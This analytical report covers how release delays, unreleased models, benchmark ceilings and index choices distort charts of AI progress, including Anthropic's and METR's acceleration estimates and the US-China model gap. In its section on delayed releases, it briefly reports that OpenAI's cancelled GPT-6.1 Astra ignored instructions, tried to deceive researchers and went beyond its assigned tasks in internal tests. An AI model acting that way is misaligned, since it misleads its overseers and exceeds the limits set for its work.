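Cost is an obvious reason a company might keep an expensive setting internal. Epoch AI lists commercial reasons, safety and competition among the reasons laboratories do not always release their best models, but it names no case in which cost was decisive. It estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026, and warns that this may be too low because the estimate can leave out the best closed models.

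### Delayed and cancelled releases

When a model is released months after it is announced, a chart of AI progress can use either date. Epoch AI lists December 20, 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025 as its release date. The model's ECI is 4.4 points above that of its predecessor, o1, and a chart based on publication dates shows this gain 117 days earlier than one based on release dates. Release dates are better for studying when the public could use an ability, and publication dates are better for studying when it existed, provided the released model is as good as the one the company first announced.

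For at least 27 days in 2026, trackers listed the wrong model as OpenAI's most capable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company had tested the model later called GPT-6 Astra and was delaying its release. On September 1, OpenAI officials told Reuters reporter Deepa Seetharaman that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release two days later.

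On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was scrapping its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. But in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

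| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a chart of release dates records |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI disclosed the delay of Astra | Nothing |
| September 3 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | A new model |
| Late September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Two new models |
| September 28 | News broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing |
| November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | A new model |

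On such a chart, OpenAI's Astra line stays flat from early September until November and then jumps, which gives the false impression of a pause in development followed by a burst. OpenAI had a newer Astra model by late September but judged it unsafe to sell. New Astra models also seem to arrive about every two months or more, although OpenAI had planned to release one after about a month.

The long-run trend may still be right. Suppose, with invented scores, that GPT-6 Astra scores 160, GPT-6.1 Astra 164 and GPT-6.2 Astra 166. The chart is four points too low for part of the autumn, but the error disappears once GPT-6.2 Astra comes out. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 162, because OpenAI had sacrificed some ability to improve its behavior, the public line would still be two points below a model that existed in September. Outsiders would need scores for GPT-6.1 Astra to know which of these happened.

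### Labels and mixed scores

Existing labels describe these cases poorly. The access labels in Epoch AI's table include "API access", "Hosted access (no API)", several kinds of open weights, and "Unreleased". "API access" is accurate for a model like Fable 5, but it omits the fact that another model answers some of the questions. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician has the label "Unreleased" and no ECI. METR put its warning about Mythos Preview in the model's name, so the warning at least stays with the result when someone copies it.

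When a restricted model has a score, the score often comes from the developer. METR runs its own tests, but Epoch AI's hacking index mixes independent results with figures from the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch read some of the British institute's results off published charts. Test conditions also vary. Most of the benchmarks allow one attempt at each task, while a model passes a test on OpenAI's simulated networks if any of 16 attempts works. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass such a test about 81% of the time.

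This matters less than it might seem because the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so a benchmark that gives every model 16 attempts just counts as easier. It is a bigger problem when models are tested under different conditions on the same benchmark. On ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better of two results for other models, one with prompts to keep trying and one without, but for the April version of Mythos Preview it had only the averages from the benchmark's website. It also had to leave out the industrial attack that only Mythos Preview had completed, because the British institute had not published the average number of steps. Both gaps probably made Mythos Preview's lead look slightly smaller.

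Filters can introduce much larger differences. Anthropic warns that its ExploitBench scores, obtained with all safeguards off, may not be comparable with leaderboard entries for models as companies sell them. Even two outside testers of the same public model may get different results. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and a tester who repeatedly asks a model to break into software could easily be flagged.

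## Does a hidden internal frontier change the slope of a trend or only its level?

A steady release delay biases only the level of a public trend, but a changing delay also biases its slope. If the delay lengthens, public progress looks slower than internal progress, and if it shortens, public progress looks faster. A rough calculation from published estimates suggests that Anthropic's delay lengthened by about a month in the year to October 2026. That would make a one-year trend look about 10% too slow, though other errors in the same data are larger.

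### How a delay changes a trend

Let G(t) be the release delay at time t, in months. The public frontier at that time is where the internal frontier stood G(t) months earlier:

public(t) = internal(t − G(t))

Suppose the internal frontier rises in a straight line and gains b points a month. The public frontier then gains

b × (1 − G′)

points a month, where G′ is how fast the delay is growing, in months per month. A constant delay has G′ = 0, so the two lines are parallel. If the delay grows by a quarter of a month every month, the public line climbs at three quarters of the true rate.

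Time horizons grow exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly, so the same formula works for them. The examples below assume the internal time horizon doubles every four months.

| What happens to the release delay | G′ | Doubling time on a public chart | Internal horizon compared with the public one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months | 0 | 4 months | 2.8 times as long throughout |
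| Grows from 3 to 9 months over two years | 0.25 | 5.3 months | 1.7 times as long at the start, 4.8 times at the end |
| Shrinks from 9 to 3 months over one year | −0.5 | 2.7 months | 4.8 times as long at the start, 1.7 times at the end |
| Grows by a month every month, because releases of better models stop | 1 | No doubling | Ratio doubles every 4 months |

In the first example, insiders are six months ahead, or one and a half doublings, so the internal level is about 2.8 times the public one (2^1.5). In the third, public progress appears 1.5 times as fast as internal progress. A forecaster would probably conclude that research had sped up, although the only change inside the companies was that they released their models sooner.

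People who explain METR's chart often advise readers to watch its slope. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, tells policymakers to care more about the slope than about whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. This is good advice as long as the delay is steady. In the second example, a forecaster who extends the 5.3-month doubling time for two years predicts that public time horizons will grow 23-fold. If the delay stops growing at the start of that period, they will grow 64-fold.

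A release delay can keep growing, but it can't shrink below zero. A company that cuts a nine-month delay to nothing gives the public nine extra months of progress only once, so an acceleration that lasts for years needs another explanation.

The size of the bias also depends on the length of the trend, because G′ is the change in the delay divided by the time over which it happened. If the delay grows by two months within half a year, public progress looks a third too slow over that period. The same two months spread over a four-year trend change its slope by only 4%. The bias is therefore a small problem for long trends but a larger one for the slope of the last few months, which forecasters most want to know.

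If a company never releases its best models, its own public record stops at its last good release. But the public frontier is the best model released by any company, so it also depends on rivals. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both release everything immediately. If A stops releasing, the public frontier stays flat for three months, until B catches up with A's last public model. After that, the trend returns to its old slope, but its level stays three months behind where it would have been for as long as A releases nothing.

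That result assumes B keeps releasing models and would have made the same progress without A's models. If B was learning from A's public models, B may slow down too. If every leading company stops releasing at about the same time, the public record stops advancing for good, and the error grows for as long as internal progress continues. The November 2026 debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future frontier models internal are worrying for forecasters mostly because both companies were having them at once.

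### Can release timing explain the acceleration on public charts?

Public trends have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released in the following six months, then repeated this as it added each new model.

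On the first three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which generate long working before they answer) and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so both the level and the slope changed. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

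WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that companies have not trained for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is not much for detecting a change in slope. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

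Epoch dates each model by its release, so these curves describe the public frontier. Quicker releases alone probably don't explain their recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score has risen 90% faster since April 2024, comparing about two years on each side. If internal progress had been steady throughout and the release delay constant before April 2024, the formula implies that the delay would then have had to shrink by 0.9 × 24, or about 22 months. Even GPT-4's unusually long delay was only about seven months.

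A smaller change in the delay could explain the acceleration under a more contrived pattern, in which the delay lengthened during the first two years and shortened during the next two. It would still have had to grow by more than seven months and then shrink by the same amount, peaking around April 2024. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May and was still training it ten weeks earlier. Changes in release timing may have added a little to the acceleration, but they can't account for most of it.

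More frequent model releases could also look like faster progress, because they add recent records to the chart. Epoch checked for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting models to get a value for every day, and its main conclusions held.

### Anthropic's test of its own trend

A developer can run the same kind of test with internal data. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the trend in AECI, its own version of ECI. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets of benchmarks are weakly linked.

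To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and dropped any model that didn't beat the ones before it. It then chose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line up to that model and another from there to Mythos Preview, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

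The ratio of the rate of progress after the break to the rate before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher ratio comes from a line covering only the 61 days between two releases. If Mythos Preview had come out two weeks earlier with the same score, that line would have been about 30% steeper. Over so short a period, an ordinary change in release timing can look like a big change in the speed of research.

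The score was also uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could measure it precisely. The company drew its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the bars as quite large. They may still be too small, because leaving out a fifth of the benchmarks changes the result less than choosing a whole new set would. For a simple average, this method gives about half the usual standard error.

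Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks, and the ratios stayed fairly stable. In another check, it rebuilt the index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It remained most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look better or worse.

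A single model above the old trend line could be a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old speed, or the first point on a steeper line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line, or about five months ahead at the old pace. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was a poor test of either explanation. It was about one point above the old line, which seemed to favor a jump, but it belonged to a different series of models and was announced nine days after Mythos Preview, far too soon for Mythos Preview to have sped up its development.

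Outsiders could also look at revenue, which has no maximum score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of frontier companies (excluding Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up simply because Anthropic made up more of the total. A capability trend can steepen in a similar way when the lead passes to a company that was already improving faster. Revenue comes mainly from models that customers can buy, so the release delay affects it too.

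### Was AI speeding up the research?

The cause of the jump matters for forecasting. If people made one unusually good discovery, progress may return to its old speed. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, each model helps build the next, and the steeper slope should last or get even steeper.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding in April that AI had not doubled its rate of progress:

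- The people behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that the models available at the time had given them no significant help.
- The trend up to Mythos Preview could reflect only help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor.
- Technical staff put their own productivity gain from the model at about fourfold, on average, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
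- Several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution alone turned out to be exaggerated when the company followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admitted that it could substantiate them least in public because the details were sensitive. The second reason is correct but would stop applying within months.

The survey is the weakest part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's previous risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a July note, METR (2026) tried to infer the gain from how much code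 Anthropic's researchers were producing. It got 2.75 to 2.91 times under one set of assumptions, and 2.33 to 2.66 times when it assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Both ranges could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if much of the new code has little value.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR began to look into the question in August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most people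 will probably remember only AP's (2026) summary of the result, "around twice as quickly".

METR's main public evidence is AECI, which now covers several more models than it did in April. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR reviewed performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

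Those unreleased models are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether the slope changed or only the level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in speed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks the single jump no longer fits once the internal models are included. He says the recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

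If hidden models accounted for the whole difference, 1.7/1.9 would equal 1 − G′, so G′ would be about 0.1 and the delay would have grown by about 1.3 months over 12 months. That is plausible, since Model 2 was also about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on the same index in July. But the figure is rough, because the newer estimate also covers a later period and the difference of 0.2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The extra points that the internal models added to the steeper line may matter more, because they made the acceleration less dependent on Mythos Preview.

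When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind its rivals and overtakes them has a steeper trend than the industry. The wider estimate also probably mixes internal data from Anthropic with public data from everyone else, because AECI takes other companies' scores from Epoch. If those companies also had better unreleased models by October, 1.4 is too low for the industry's internal frontier. It is still a better starting point for forecasting AI in general than figures showing a twofold speedup at one company.

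METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered when progress first picked up in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into AI making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

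In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much help researchers would need for overall progress to double. Some progress comes from increases in training compute, which was not growing any faster. If compute contributes half and better methods the other half, methods must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labor speeds up, labor must become nine times as fast (three squared). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required labor speedup at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

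Anthropic's April estimate implied that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold gain in labor. The disagreement is over how much extra labor can speed up progress when computing power is limited. METR's result fits Cotra's figure somewhat better. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their gain from internal models at about 12-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labor, and the 40-fold estimate is right, that gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. But staff surveys are too unreliable to settle the disagreement.

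Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among what METR saw but could not describe. The public case relies on AECI, whose range across methods starts at 1.1. METR's judgment that progress has doubled deserves more weight than that range alone would justify, since its staff saw the other evidence, but accepting it means trusting them on the evidence that matters most.

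A second METR document shows how much a redaction can change a reader's impression. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without it. Someone reading only this public version could reasonably have imagined a speedup of 1.3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that more likely too high than too low, and still thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

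METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the project or see the redacted evidence, reads METR's findings as meaning that Anthropic has crossed its separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

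### Models that nobody can measure properly

A trend can also flatten because the tests are too easy. On a chart, this measurement ceiling can look just like a growing release delay.

ECI's formula shows how gains in ability raise a benchmark score less as the score nears its ceiling. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a model that improves from an ECI of 145.4 to 150.4 should go from 50% to about 74%. A model that improves from 165.4 to 170.4 also gains five points, but its score should rise only from about 98.4% to 99.4%. On a test of 100 questions, that is one extra correct answer, which could easily be luck.

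METR's time horizon has a similar problem with long tasks, which is why it has a 16-hour warning. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that even after the January 2026 update, METR had only 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. The 80% time horizon is always shorter, so it stays within the range of task lengths for longer.

The resulting errors can be larger than those from hidden models. The 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that METR had tested, spans more than three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is almost 15 months of progress, which is more than the error from a constant six-month release delay.

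Access to hidden models doesn't remove the limit on what benchmarks can measure. Anthropic had full access to Mythos Preview and still lacked enough hard benchmarks to measure its capabilities precisely. METR noted in its October assessment that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which could have made the newest models look closer together than they were and hidden some of the acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were also becoming harder to measure, so releasing every model would not have solved the problem.

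Harder tests remove the ceiling on scores, and they can do so for past models too. If METR builds longer tasks and runs both old and new models on them, it can re-estimate the whole trend. But new tests can't correct the part of a trend that depends on a model nobody outside the company has run.

### Which data would tell the cases apart?

Most of the cases are easy to tell apart if each model has a score on a common test and two dates: when the company's staff first used it and when it was released. A forecaster could then plot the scores against each set of dates and compare the slopes.

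| What is really happening | Trend by release date | Trend by first internal use | Same models on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant release delay | Correct slope, but late | Correct slope | No change |
| Growing release delay | Too shallow | Correct slope | No change |
| Shrinking release delay | Too steep | Correct slope | No change |
| Some models never released | Flat, or follows rivals | Correct only if it includes those models | No change |
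| Faster research, with a constant delay | Becomes steeper | Becomes steeper | Still steeper |
| Measurement ceiling | Flattens | Flattens | Slope recovers |

Both dates are already available for Mythos Preview, and they are 42 days apart. Estimating a change in slope requires a series of delays, all counted from the same kind of event, but companies have published different starting points, such as the end of training and the first day of outside testing. Early and final versions of a model may also differ in ability, so the score should be for the version staff were using on the first date.

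A company could publish these dates a year late without revealing much to competitors about its current models. Forecasters could then correct a long trend, except for its most recent part. For models that a company never releases, such as Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra, forecasters would also need test scores, so the company would have to run the tests itself or give an evaluator access.

Correcting for a ceiling requires access to old models, and some of the models METR dropped in January were no longer available. If a company withdraws a model before anyone runs the harder test on it, the early part of the trend stays on the old scale, and outsiders can't tell whether a later change in slope came from the models or from the new tasks.

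## What do trackers get wrong about Chinese AI?

Trackers overlook some Chinese models and lack scores for others, which tends to make Chinese AI look further behind the United States than it is. Public benchmarks tend to make the lag look smaller than it is. In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the best American models that outsiders could use, although the lag was under two months in one popular ranking. The gap between the two countries' internal models could be quite different.

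### Missing models and missing compute figures

In a comparison of training compute in China and elsewhere, Epoch AI warned that it may still cover Chinese models less well than others, despite a focused effort to improve. Its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites. They thought the problem was limited among frontier models. Chinese benchmarks and official registers could fill some of the gap.

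If trackers missed a Chinese model, it is unlikely to have been the most capable in the world. According to Epoch AI, US developers built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between 2023 and December 2025, and Chinese models were always at least four months behind. To set a world record, a missed model would have had to be at least four months ahead of the best Chinese model that trackers knew about.

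Missing a model can easily change the measured gap between the countries, though. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking reached an ECI of 145.3 in July 2025. The next Chinese models to come within a fraction of a point of that score were Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max in September and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. If Epoch had missed the July model, China would have appeared to reach that level two months late, or more than three months late if Epoch had also left out closed models. If coverage improves over the years, Chinese progress will look faster than it was, because the early part of the trend line will be too low.

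Omissions distort counts of models more easily than records, since every missed model lowers the count. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index credited the US with 50 notable models and China with 30. The index takes its list from Epoch AI, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the list is not a census. Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement for its own compute comparison because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

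That comparison used a January 7, 2025 snapshot of the database, which held 2,361 models. Epoch removed those without a date or a compute figure, which left 2,233, including 485 with at least one developer headquartered in China. (These counts are puzzling, since only 1,429 records in the much larger database of November 2026 have a compute figure.) Epoch then excluded separately fine-tuned versions of other models, kept those among the ten largest in their region by training compute, and narrowed these to language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. For 11 important models without a compute estimate, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores.

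The training compute of these models had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021, against 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At China's growth rate, it would have needed about two years to get to where the rest of the world already was, which implies a gap of roughly eightfold (2.9²). The difference in growth depends somewhat on the analysis. Using only the largest model at any time gives 3.1-fold in China against 4.2-fold elsewhere, and another way of choosing the curves gives 3.5-fold against 4.3-fold.

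Missed models could explain part of that difference but probably not all of it. Suppose Epoch had complete data for late 2021 but missed the biggest Chinese models of late 2024, so its Chinese trend line ended at half the true compute. The true growth rate would then be about 3.6-fold a year. For the true rate to be 4.8-fold, the line would have to end at a fifth of the true compute, and it seems unlikely that Epoch overlooked that many very large models.

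The comparison is almost two years old, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists nothing between April and November 2026 that updates it. The newer evidence is about chips. Epoch estimates that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes China's total very uncertain. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if Epoch is right about the other two thirds, China's total could be from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100 equivalents.

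A company's chip supply limits what it can train but doesn't reveal how much compute it used for a particular model. Public estimates of that figure are becoming scarcer. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table has one for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, but none for its successor K2.6 or for Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Most recent American models also lack an estimate, so a new comparison of Chinese and American training compute would rest on guesses for both countries.

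Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, revealed more than most when they disclosed their spending on research computing as they prepared to sell shares in early 2026. Epoch AI could then compare that spending with the cost of their published models. Its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share that went to final training runs at 22.6% for MiniMax, 12.3% for Z.ai and 9.6% for OpenAI. On these figures, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs but 35 times as much on research computing as a whole. A chart of training compute therefore understates OpenAI's lead in total research computing.

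### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

In June 2025, METR published tests of six DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. The best of them, an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, had a time horizon of 31 minutes. That put it between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 (39 minutes), so it was six or seven months behind.

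The lag varied a lot from model to model. The original DeepSeek-R1 was only three or four months behind when it came out in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had about the same time horizon as GPT-4, which was 18 months older. METR later estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at about 58 minutes, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out eight months earlier. The uncertainty intervals are wide (13 to 64 minutes for the updated R1), although some of the error probably affects every model alike, because METR gave them all the same tasks.

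This series has since lapsed. METR's list of evaluation reports has no Chinese entry after June 2025, and louismegatron noted in April 2026 that the current version of the time horizon data had no Chinese models. This may be partly because METR dropped some older models that it considered too far from the frontier. Using the older data, louismegatron argues that Chinese models could match the best Western ones by trying every task twice, and still cost less. The argument depends on each attempt succeeding or failing independently, and on someone being able to tell which attempt worked. But a model often fails the same task every time, as GPT-5's results showed, so a second try may add nothing.

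The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now publishes the most regular tests of Chinese models, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs. Its method resembles the ECI's but uses individual tasks and gives them all the same slope. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted equally, and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about six months.

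In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models on several public rankings. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares K3 with American models on two indices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds some later estimates for models that anyone can download. The best of these models are now mostly Chinese.

| Date | Measure | Models | Lag | Source |
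|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Time horizon | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 6 to 7 months | METR |
| 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | ECI | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
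| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Best open-weight models | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | ECI for hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model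 using a stronger model's output).

Kimi K3's preliminary ECI was 155.5 and Claude Fable 5's was 160, a difference of under 3%. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 4.5-point gap equals about four months of progress. The percentage is correct but meaningless on this scale, because adding 100 points to every model's score would shrink it without changing the gap in months.

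### Why the estimates disagree

Kimi K3's measured lag depends mainly on the choice of index, which changes it from under two months to about five in the same week. scaling01 points out that tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and that its weights ignore how hard each test is. The ECI accounts for difficulty and includes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

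Moonshot's own selection of benchmarks was even more favorable. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, but 24 of these tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking. The British and American institutes did test hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model never gained full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

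The estimated lag also depends on how an analyst matches models, since their scores are never exactly equal. Kimi K3 scores between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, which gives the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing smooth trend lines instead gives a lag of 6.1 months.

Epoch AI says open-weight models trailed by four months, or eight ECI points. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, eight points should take almost seven months. The mismatch may arise because the frontier moves in jumps. For example, if a closed model beat the record by eight points last month, an open model that has just matched the old record is eight points behind but only one month late.

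All these lags measure how long ago the US was where China is now, so a big jump at the frontier doesn't affect them until a Chinese model gets near it. scaling01 estimates that Claude Mythos Preview would have an ECI of about 161, which is too far above Kimi K3 to change the lag. Extending the Chinese trend suggests that China will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months (with a range of about nine to 14) after Anthropic announced the model. Someone who wants to know how long an American lead will last needs a forecast like this, which is much less certain than a measure of the past.

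CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The public versions would have done worse at hacking, so comparing the models people in each country can buy would show a smaller gap.

### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train toward a benchmark if they can see its questions. A 2026 analysis tested whether this matters by measuring how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open one did. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

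CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar split. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests, some of which it keeps private, put it eight months behind.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
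| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

The likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily toward public tests. A model trained on tasks that closely resemble a test will improve more on that test than at anything else, even if it never saw leaked answers. American companies do this too, so the extra months on private tests reflect only how much more the developers of open models do it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to be seen right behind the leaders. But he says it would be naive to attribute their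 success to overfitting, and he considers their models genuinely strong.

The private tests are also harder than the mathematics and science tests, on which every model scores close to or above 90%, leaving little room for a gap to appear. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public but also hard, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as badly on it, relative to the American models, as it did on the private tests. Some of the apparent effect of private questions is therefore probably due to their difficulty.

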